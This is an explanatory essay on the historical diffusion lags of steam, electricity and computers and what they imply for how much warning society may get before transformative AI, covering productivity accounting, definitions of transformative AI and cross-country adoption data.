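# What the slow spread of past general-purpose technologies implies for warning time before transformative AI

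## What would count as warning of transformative AI?

A general-purpose technology is used across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further innovation in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Each took decades to raise measured productivity. Many people infer that artificial intelligence, if it is the next technology of this kind, will also spread slowly enough for society to see the change coming. A government that expects twenty years' notice can wait for evidence before it acts, so much of policy depends on whether the inference is sound.

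What counts as warning depends partly on which event the warning is about. People use "AI transforms the economy" for several events that could happen years or decades apart, and slow spread delays some of them far more than others.

### General-purpose technologies

The three-part definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, restate its criteria as pervasiveness (the technology spreads to most sectors), improvement (it gets better over time, which keeps lowering its users' costs) and innovation spawning (it makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce). They add that most technologies have all three properties to some degree, so whether a technology counts as general-purpose is also a matter of degree. Of the two technologies they study, electricity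 spread more widely and evenly across American industry, while information technology improved much faster, with its price falling at least 100 times faster than electricity's had.

Economists single out general-purpose technologies because of their effect on growth. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) illustrate this effect by comparing the light bulb with the electric dynamo. Cheap bulbs let people see their work better and have fewer accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed them. Once nearly every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed at its new level and the extra growth stopped. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, also let factory owners remove the belts that had carried power from a central engine and lay out their buildings differently. Each of these follow-on innovations gave growth its own temporary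 boost, and because the boosts overlapped, growth stayed higher for longer.

Besides general-purpose technologies, Baily and colleagues describe a class of inventions that make research itself more productive, such as the microscope. They judge that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, belongs to both classes. An important special case of AI's role in research is AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and development.

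### From invention to diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work in the online law journal Jotwell gives an example of each. Building the next large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) is invention, using the model to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. "Product development" is a clearer name for the middle stage, since economists use "innovation" for many other things. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Early adoption covers individuals who build simple apps with AI, and his example of adaptation is extreme personalisation.

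Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to start using a technology. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy, including the changes in organisations and rules that full use requires. A law firm adopts a research tool when it buys it. If two of its lawyers open the tool once a month, the firm still works as it did before, and its intensity of use, which is how much an adopter uses the technology, is close to zero. A survey that counts adopters would still include this firm.

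A diffusion lag is the time from a technology's introduction to some stated later point, such as half of firms using it or a rise in productivity. The figure means little unless both points are specified. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894 because electricity supplied one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry in about that year. But Thomas Edison had invented the incandescent bulb in 1879 and had a large central power station running in New York by 1882. The computer era begins in 1971 by the same one-percent standard, nineteen years after a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 US presidential election. Counting from 1952 instead would add nineteen years to every lag for computers. Jovanovic and Rousseau chose one percent to have a common standard for the two technologies, and they do not insist that it is the right threshold.

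### Productivity

Most historical diffusion lags that people quote for these technologies end with a rise in productivity, of which there are two main measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS, lists many reasons why it can rise, among them new technology, more skilled workers, better management and simply more machinery per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined. Its growth is the part of output growth that growth in those two inputs does not explain:

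*TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)*

Suppose that output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and that capital earns a third of all income. Labour productivity then grows by about 2 percent. TFP grows by 3 − 1.33 − 0.67 = 1 percent, and the other percentage point of labour productivity growth comes from workers having more equipment.

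TFP growth is what remains after a subtraction, so it captures more than technology. The OECD's *Industry level multifactor productivity growth*, which uses another name for TFP, lists changes in how fully firms use their capacity, economies of scale and measurement error among the other things it includes. When firms spend heavily on reorganising around a new technology, statisticians mostly don't count that spending as investment, so measured productivity first understates the true gain and later overstates it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

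### Two definitions of transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, wrote that readers tended to picture something much smaller, perhaps because people often talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

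A comparison with the industrial revolution still leaves a lot to judgement, and Karnofsky offered a more detailed test that AI could pass in any of three ways. It would pass if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale. It would also pass if it could perform, for roughly what human workers cost, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third way is for a technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to be the main driver of such a transition.

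Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the same organisation, gave a numerical definition in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Under this definition, transformative AI is software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The factor of ten comes from an analogy in Cotra's 2020 report on the subject. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and by about 1 percent a year after 1850. Applying the same multiple to present growth of 2 to 3 percent gives 20 to 30 percent a year.

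Readers often overlook a condition in Cotra's written definition: the tenfold acceleration is what would happen if people used the software everywhere it was profitable to do so. The definition therefore describes the software's potential rather than its actual spread. In *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra similarly told Docker about systems "capable of causing" the acceleration. As a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI, Cotra forecast an even earlier date, when developers could afford the computation to train a single model that would set off the transition if copies of it ran everywhere. That forecast centred on the 2050s, which no longer seems plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but the definition remains in use.

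Transformative AI in Cotra's sense could therefore exist in a year when the world economy grows by 3 percent and most firms have never used it. Slow diffusion doesn't delay its arrival, because diffusion comes afterwards. Under Karnofsky's first definition, by contrast, AI qualifies only once it has brought about the transition, and people might agree only in hindsight that it had done so.

Some disputes about timing arise from this difference. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may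 both be correct.

### Warning time

Warning time is the time between a signal that people could recognise and the event it warns of. Part of it goes on responding, and only the rest is slack:

*warning time = date of the event − date of the recognisable signal*

*useful warning time = warning time − time needed to respond*

A signal should be dated from when people could have read it, which may be well after the underlying change began. If productivity picks up in the spring, statisticians publish the figure in the autumn, and economists need three more years of figures to rule out a blip, then the warning time starts at the end of those three years. A leading indicator, which is a measure that moves before the event of interest, can still come too late to help if the response takes longer than the lead. If the event happens before people can read the signal, the warning time is negative.

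People might want warning of three different events. One is the large-scale replacement of workers. This requires a great many employers to buy AI systems, learn to trust them and reorganize their work, so it can hardly happen long before AI is widely adopted. Another is explosive growth, an actual acceleration of the kind Cotra's definition describes as possible. This would also require wide use of AI, in construction and manufacturing as well as in offices.

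The remaining event is the arrival of AI capabilities that could do irreversible harm before AI is widely adopted. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of general intelligence might pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. A single developer, government or criminal group with access could cause such harm, however little the rest of the economy uses AI. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that such a point of no return could come years before economic growth speeds up (*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*).

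An invented timeline shows how the same diffusion lag affects the three differently. Suppose a company finishes training a system that meets Cotra's definition in year 0 and starts selling it in year 1. Firms adopt it slowly. Productivity statistics show a clear gain in year 13, firms replace workers on a large scale in year 25, and in year 30 half of all firms have reorganized their work around the system and growth becomes explosive. The diffusion lag, measured from the end of training to that halfway point, is thirty years. Suppose also that in year 2 a small group uses the system, or a slightly better successor, to do irreversible harm. Finally, suppose governments need eight years to adapt schools, taxes and pensions, and three years to set up safeguards against misuse.

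| Event | Year of event | Years needed to respond | Useful warning if the signal is the product launch (year 1) | Useful warning if the signal is the productivity figures (year 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale replacement of workers | 25 | 8 | 16 years | 4 years |
| Explosive growth | 30 | 8 | 21 years | 9 years |
| Irreversible harm | 2 | 3 | −2 years | −14 years |

Someone who waits for the productivity figures still has time to prepare for the first two events, but at most half as much as someone who acted at the launch. The figures arrive eleven years after the harm, and even acting at the launch would be too late to prepare for it. If the diffusion lag were fifty years instead of thirty, the first two events would come later, but the harm would still come in year 2.

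The harm could come later. If it required a much stronger system that nobody could build until year 15, the launch in year 1 would give eleven useful years. But those years would come from slow progress in AI capabilities, not from slow adoption by firms. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction for policy. They want safety and security measures to respond to developments in capability, and they think labour and education policy can follow the economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust.

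Even for the first two events, the table is reassuring only if the thirty-year figure holds. That figure fits the electrification of American factories, where, according to Sarma and colleagues, productivity gains came two to four decades after initial adoption. But they also warn against assuming the same gap for AI, since a company can distribute software through the cloud almost instantly.

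## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity, and why?

Sarma and colleagues put the lag for factory electrification at two to four decades. Steam took about eighty years to raise productivity much, and computers took about twenty-five years or more than forty, depending on where the count begins. Reluctance to buy the new machines explains only part of these delays. For decades steam engines cost too much to run for most purposes, and many factories that had bought electric motors went on working much as they had under steam.

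### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. In 1800 Britain's steam engines had a combined capacity of 35,000 horsepower, less than a third that of its waterwheels, and steam did not match water power until about 1830. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) used figures like these to estimate how much steam added to the growth of British labour productivity between 1760 and 1910.

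Crafts's method is growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources in the same way as the formula for TFP. A new kind of equipment can add to growth because workers have more of it or because it becomes cheaper to provide. The gain from having more of it is:

*contribution of extra steam power = steam engines' share of national income × growth in steam horsepower per worker*

Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year. But income from steam engines was only 0.1 percent of national income, so the extra power added about 0.004 percentage points a year to growth. Between 1850 and 1870, horsepower per worker grew slightly faster, by 5.2 percent a year, but the engines' share of income had risen to 1.2 percent, so their contribution to growth was about fifteen times larger.

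Crafts estimates the gain from cheaper steam power by multiplying the fall in the yearly cost of one horsepower by the number of horsepower in use. From 1870 to 1910, this cost fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Britain had 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving came to about £38 million a year, or 1.8 percent of national output. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. Crafts makes similar estimates for railways, which then ran entirely on steam.

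| Period | Stationary steam engines | Railways | Total contribution to labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity during the classic decades of the industrial revolution. Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on productivity at about eighty years. Most of that effect came from railways, which were not in commercial use on any scale for the first sixty of those years. Britain's first major line, from Liverpool to Manchester, opened in 1830. Railways then expanded quickly, and by 1855 their capital was worth 30 percent of a year's national output.

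Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, like Crafts, attributes the late gains to the small size of the industries that first used steam. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and non-transport services used hardly any. Early engines also burned much more coal than later ones. For the same amount of work, the type of engine that preceded Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and those of the early twentieth century burned 2. Because high pressure required stronger boilers, it became worthwhile in textile mills only from the 1840s. One horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so mill owners who kept their waterwheels in those years were usually making a sensible choice.

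These estimates leave out spillovers, which are gains that a technology makes possible elsewhere without earning its owners anything. Crafts thinks steam's spillovers were negligible before 1850, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power and canals had already helped Manchester and Birmingham grow. They were probably larger later, when better engines with steadier power encouraged bigger factories. Including spillovers would increase the estimated gains from steam but wouldn't make them appear any earlier.

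### From one engine to a motor on every machine

According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year. American factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Yet total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. The surge therefore began about forty years after the first central stations.

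*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) uses engineering journals of the time to reconstruct what factory owners were doing in those years. Before electricity, one large steam engine or waterwheel powered a whole factory. It turned long metal line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. All the shafting turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

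At first, factory owners who bought electric motors put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. It stood in the basement near the engine it had replaced, and everything between the motor and the looms stayed the same. The owners could now use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the weavers worked as before.

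In the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a much shorter shaft, an arrangement engineers called group drive. A General Electric plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to drive about 40 separate shops. One shop could now stop without stopping the others, and no power was wasted turning shafts for idle shops. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so saving a quarter of it lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

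The last step was unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It looked like a poor way to save power. The machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be fairly small, but a machine's own motor has to meet that machine's highest demand. Unit drive could need five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines.

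Electric drive was valuable mainly because it let owners change the layout of the factory. Machines no longer had to line up with shafts, so owners could arrange them in the order the work passed through them, and workers spent less time carrying parts. Cranes could travel through the space where shafts had hung. Lighting improved, and belts no longer slipped and slowed the machines. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Their output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent, and sometimes more, without added space, machines or workers. Well-informed engineers therefore knew of the gain nearly twenty years before it appeared in the figures for manufacturing as a whole.

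Most factories could not get the full gain from electricity in their existing buildings. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) point out in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* that factories had several storeys, reinforced to carry the machines' weight, to keep the machines close to the central power source. An owner could fit a motor to every machine in such a building, an arrangement called unit drive, but work would still have to move between floors. Unit drive worked best in a long, single-storey building, which could also have lighter walls and a lighter roof because they no longer held up the shafting. Owners had little reason to build one until they needed a new factory anyway.

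The machines had to change as well. Toolmakers had built them to take power from belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

### The S-curve of electrification

A new technology often spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. Plotted against time, its share of use forms an S. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

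*share in year t = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))*

Here *m* is the year in which the share reaches half, and *r* is the rate of spread. To find *r*, it helps to work with the odds, which are the share divided by what remains (a share of 80 percent gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4). On a logistic curve the logarithm of the odds rises by *r* every year, so:

*r = (ln of the odds at the end − ln of the odds at the start) / number of years*

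Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 50 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1929. The odds were 0.053, 1 and 4, and their natural logarithms are −2.94, 0 and 1.39, so *r* was about 0.147 a year for the first twenty years and 0.139 for the last ten. These rates are close enough for a single curve to pass near all three points. At 0.147 a year, the share supplied by electric motors would take about thirty years to rise from 10 percent to 90 percent.

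A curve with two adjustable parameters can easily fit three round numbers, and Devine's more detailed figures fit less well. The table compares them with a curve that has a rate of 0.147 and reaches half in 1919. The last column gives the growth of output per hour in manufacturing, which Devine took from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric motors' actual share of drive capacity | Share on the logistic curve | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
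|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 19% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 50% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 81% | 72% |

Electrification outpaced the curve in the first decade and then slowed. Calculated decade by decade, *r* falls from about 0.18 to 0.12 and then to slightly below that. Motors' share of drive capacity still climbed steadily throughout. But output per hour grew a little more slowly in each decade up to 1919, while that share went from a twentieth to half, and only then rose sharply.

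The motors' share of capacity measures adoption, but it doesn't distinguish a motor that turned an old line shaft for 1,200 looms from motors fitted to individual machines, known as unit drive. Data on the spread of unit drive would be more useful, but nobody collected it comprehensively. Devine therefore inferred from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

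### Why the surge came in the 1920s

David and Wright attribute the surge to two largely independent developments that came together after the war and both depended on politics, rather than to electricity alone.

Electricity's effect on productivity depended partly on cheap power from utilities. In 1909, 64 percent of factories' motor capacity ran on electricity the factories generated themselves, which small firms often could not afford to do. By 1919, 57 percent ran on purchased electricity. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper per unit of output, but a large station needs a large market. Utilities got one partly because state regulation largely replaced regulation by towns and cities, which let them build regional networks and attract investment. Their rates fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917.

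The other development was the end of mass immigration from Europe. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this immigration, and Congress then ended it by law. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years before. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully, and fewer workers left. The new factories needed a stable, carefully chosen workforce because an interruption at one point could hold up all production. An investment boom also let firms build new factories from scratch.

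Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests one or more general causes. How much electric motors contributed is less clear. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, takes an estimate from David and Wright's comparison of industries that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3 percent annual TFP growth in manufacturing in the 1920s, which leaves more than half for other causes. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, mentions another possible cause, the rise of large firms run by salaried managers. In the early 1920s Henry Ford's company, which had bought mines and shipping to control its supplies, cut the time from iron ore to finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

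In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), a later version of their paper, David and Wright conclude that a new technology's impact typically depends on coincidences of timing like these. If so, forty years is not a fixed delay, even for electricity. Without the war and the immigration laws, the same motors might have raised productivity more gradually or at another date.

Ristuccia and Solomou compared labour productivity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. In Britain it grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1870 to 1913, 1.5 percent from 1913 to 1929, and 2.5 percent from 1929 to 1937. Japan's growth rose from 0.9 percent a year before 1927 to 3.1 percent over the next eleven years. Both countries had electrified their factories later than the United States. Germany's productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1925 to 1938, but it had grown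 almost as fast in two earlier decades, so Ristuccia and Solomou find no lasting acceleration there. They attribute this to the damage of the war years. Electrification came with productivity surges about a decade apart in three countries and with no clear surge in the fourth.

Ristuccia and Solomou also question the date of the American surge. After separating the long-run trend from the business cycle, they find that the trend sped up between 1906 and 1924, and they treat part of the gain in the 1920s as cyclical. David and Wright answer such doubts by pointing to the size of the break: trend growth in labour productivity rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 percent in 1919–29. If Ristuccia and Solomou are right, the lag from the first power stations to faster productivity growth was closer to twenty-five years than forty. But their method uses decades of later data to find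 the trend, so nobody could have used it to detect the change in 1910.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

American productivity growth slowed while computers were spreading. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that labour productivity grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox or the productivity paradox.

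Around 1990 Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo to explain why computers had done little for measured productivity. By 1900 American factories had been using electric motors for almost two decades, also with little effect on the productivity figures. On this view, Solow had looked for the gains from computers too early, and they would appear once firms had reorganised around the technology.

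The productivity gains from computers seemed to arrive in the second half of the 1990s, when American labour productivity growth picked up after nearly a quarter of a century of sluggish growth. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributed about two thirds of the speed-up to information technology, through its wider use and faster efficiency gains in making computers. Later figures from the same economists, which Crafts reproduces, attribute an even larger share to it. Labour productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points, from 1.54 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001. The measured contribution of information technology rose by 0.92 points, from 0.87 to 1.79, while changes in the contributions of other sources roughly cancelled out.

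More than two fifths of that 1.79 came from TFP growth in the industry that produced the equipment. The surge therefore came partly from firms getting better at making computers and chips, rather than from offices and shops becoming more productive by using them. The length of the diffusion lag also depends on the starting date. It is about twenty-five years if the computer era begins in 1971, as Jovanovic and Rousseau have it, and forty-three if it begins with the mainframe of 1952.

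The surge lasted about ten years. From around 2005, American labour productivity growth fell back close to its earlier rate, although firms kept buying computers and the internet kept spreading. Kishtainy mentions two common explanations for weak growth since then. One is weak demand after the financial crisis, and the other is Robert Gordon's argument that inventors had already made the easiest discoveries. Weak demand cannot explain how the slowdown began, because the slowdown started before the crisis. In Baily and colleagues' comparison, the slowdown fits the light bulb, which gave a one-off boost, better than the dynamo, which gave overlapping boosts.

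### Was there a paradox at all?

In the 2001 paper, Crafts argues that economists had no reason to be puzzled by computers in the first place. Applying the same growth accounting to all three technologies gives these contributions to growth:

| Technology and country | Early period | Contribution (percentage points a year) | Later period | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
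| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.01 | 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

The early period for electricity includes the boom of the 1920s, which raises its average. Even so, information technology was adding more to growth in the years when Solow could not see it in the productivity statistics than electricity did on average over three decades, and far more than steam ever did. For Crafts, the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon, since historians already knew how little even famous inventions could add at first. Crafts cites an estimate that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower.

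Solow's observation and Crafts's estimates are compatible. Information technology accounted for about half of American labour productivity growth from 1974 to 1990, but the total was only 1.36 percent a year because other sources had come to contribute so little. We can't tell from total productivity growth how much one technology is adding when other sources of growth are changing too.

Crafts's comparison has weaknesses, some of which he points out. American statistics adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, but no such adjustment exists for steam engines or electric motors. Without the adjustment, the early contribution of information technology would be nearly 0.2 percentage points lower, about the same as electricity's. Growth accounting also assumes that firms earn a normal return on what they buy. A company that bought computers and got nothing from them would still add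 to the measured contribution, so the method cannot show whether firms were using computers well.

Crafts concedes part of the paradox. Most of electricity's contribution in the 1920s came from spillovers, chiefly the reorganisation of factories, and without them electricity would have contributed about 0.3 points a year. Computers produced no visible spillovers of this kind. Using data on American industries for 1974 to 1991, the economist Kevin Stiroh could not rule out that investment in computers had no effect on their TFP. Some economists blame the statistics for this, since the output of service industries is hard to measure and spending on reorganisation mostly goes uncounted, as in the productivity J-curve.

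### The causes of delay

The histories suggest five main causes for the long lags, and their importance varied from one technology to another.

- Old equipment still worked. Few manufacturers were willing to scrap a serviceable steam plant, and Devine found utilities selling most easily to firms that were putting up new factories. One shoe factory in Maine turned its line shafts with electric motors until 1962.
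- Users had to redesign what they did. In factories this meant new buildings and machine tools. For computers it meant changing how people worked, and Crafts cites research on individual firms in which the productivity gains came with a delay, after such changes.
- People had to learn what the technology was good for. Engineers began to debate group drive against unit drive in the 1890s, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought the choice difficult without knowing all the conditions in a factory. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them free of charge, because productivity did not rise automatically once a motor was in place.
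- The technology needed infrastructure. Small factories could not use electric drive until utilities reached them, and steam locomotives needed thousands of miles of track.
- Early versions were expensive or poor. The yearly cost of a steam horsepower fell by four fifths between 1830 and 1910, and almost none of the progress came in the three decades before 1830. Computers improved much faster, which probably helps to explain why their effect on productivity came sooner than that of steam.

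Removing one of these causes shortens the lag only as far as the next one allows. A factory owner given free motors in 1905 would still have lacked cheap purchased power, suitable machine tools and a building to put them in. Unlike the others, the last two causes delay the point at which the technology is worth adopting at all. Much of steam's eighty-year lag was this kind of delay.

Old equipment stays in use because its owner has already paid for it. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $90, of which $60 is wages and $30 is materials and power. A new electric factory would need only $40 in wages and $25 in materials and power, but it would also have to earn back $30 per unit for the building and machines, bringing the cost to $95. The owner does better to keep the old factory, even though the new one would have much higher output per hour of work. If wages then rise by half, the old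 factory's cost goes up to $120 and the new one's to $115, so rebuilding becomes worthwhile. David and Wright think the changes of the 1920s involved more than replacing expensive labour with machines, because the industries where output per hour grew fastest also tended to have the largest gains in output per unit of capital. But the example shows how an immigration law that raised wages could make factories switch to electric drive sooner, even with no improvement in the motors.

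## Are technologies spreading faster, and how fast is AI spreading?

Steam, electricity and computers are only three technologies, and their lags were measured mostly in the countries that led in using them. Economists have also estimated how long dozens of technologies took to spread around the world. Newer ones have spread faster on average, and AI has reached American workers faster than the personal computer did. But people who quote these numbers often confuse when a technology arrives in a country, how many people and firms adopt it, and how much of their work they do with it.

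### How long a technology takes to reach a country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) put the average at 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The newest estimate, from economists at the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, is 41 years. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), added mobile networks, wind and solar power and electric cars, and covered 31 technologies in 139 countries. The three averages are close partly because the studies share a method and much of their data.

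The economists did not look up when the first telephone or tractor reached each country. They inferred the date from the way use grew afterwards. Comin and Hobijn had noticed that the growth curves of a technology in different countries have nearly the same shape. One country's curve may lie to the right of another's because the technology arrived later, or below it because people there use the technology less. In simplified form, the equation for each curve is:

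*log of use in year t = the country's level + trend × t + b × ln(t − year of invention − adoption lag)*

Because of the last term, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly later. The logarithm in that term rises by 0.69 between the first and second years after arrival, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and fifty-first. The bend in a country's curve therefore indicates how long ago the technology arrived there.

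This adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, averaged over rich and poor countries. It does not measure how long the leading economy takes to become more productive. For electricity, Fink and colleagues count from 1882 and find an average lag of 49 years across 73 countries. The United States had electricity from the start, and its factories' productivity surged about forty years later, but the similarity between the two numbers is a coincidence. For personal computers, the average lag was 14 years, counted from 1973. By that estimate, they had reached the average country by 1987, the year Solow remarked that computers did not show up in the productivity statistics.

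Comin and Mestieri found that, over two centuries, poorer countries narrowed the gap in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones.

The estimates for individual technologies show both the speed-up and its exceptions:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before arrival (years) |
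|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues summarise the trend as a fall in lags from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The second figure doesn't match their own estimates, because the only technologies in their sample from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. Fifteen years is closer to 16.5, the average for everything in the sample invented since 1950. The lags for 3G and 4G also measure coverage, which is easier to achieve than adoption, since the data count people who live within reach of a network whether or not they use it.

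In advanced economies, the lag shrinks by about 0.7 percent for each later year of invention, so it halves in roughly a century. Extending that trend gives a lag of about ten years for a technology invented in 2022. But the year of invention explains only a fifth of the variation in these countries' lags, and solar power and electric cars, though fairly recent, are far from the trend.

All these averages come from technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri, chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, which leaves out inventions that failed or that only a few countries ever used. We can use the averages to estimate how long AI might take to spread if it succeeds, but not how likely it is to succeed.

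The selection probably also exaggerates the speed-up. Fink and colleagues' data on 4G end in 2023, so a technology introduced in 2009 could enter the sample only if it spread within fourteen years. Old technologies had two centuries to qualify, so the sample includes slow ones too. Fink and colleagues also dropped imprecise estimates and those that had a country adopting a technology more than ten years before its invention. That removed 43 percent of the combinations of country and technology, including the 2G mobile network estimates for 87 of the 110 countries with data. The internet almost certainly spread faster than the telephone, but the size of the general speed-up is much less certain.

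### Which year is AI's year zero?

Anyone who forecasts by analogy has to add a past lag to the year in which AI began, and there are at least three reasonable candidates. In 1956 a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a field of research under that name. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, after which the methods behind today's AI took over the field. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to the general public. Adding 15 and 40 years to each gives:

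| Year zero | Plus 15 years | Plus 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1971 | 1996 |
| 2012 | 2027 | 2052 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 2062 |

The choice of year zero moves the forecast by up to 66 years, and the choice of lag moves it by 25. Both dates calculated from 1956 have already passed. The count could reasonably start later, since the programs of 1956 had little in common with current systems, but the historical lags also depend on where counting starts. Fink and colleagues count electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Their 37-year lag would have been much shorter if they had started with the first electric cars that large numbers of people wanted to buy. A forecaster who counts from AI's first popular product should use past lags that also start at the first popular product, and the cross-country studies don't provide those.

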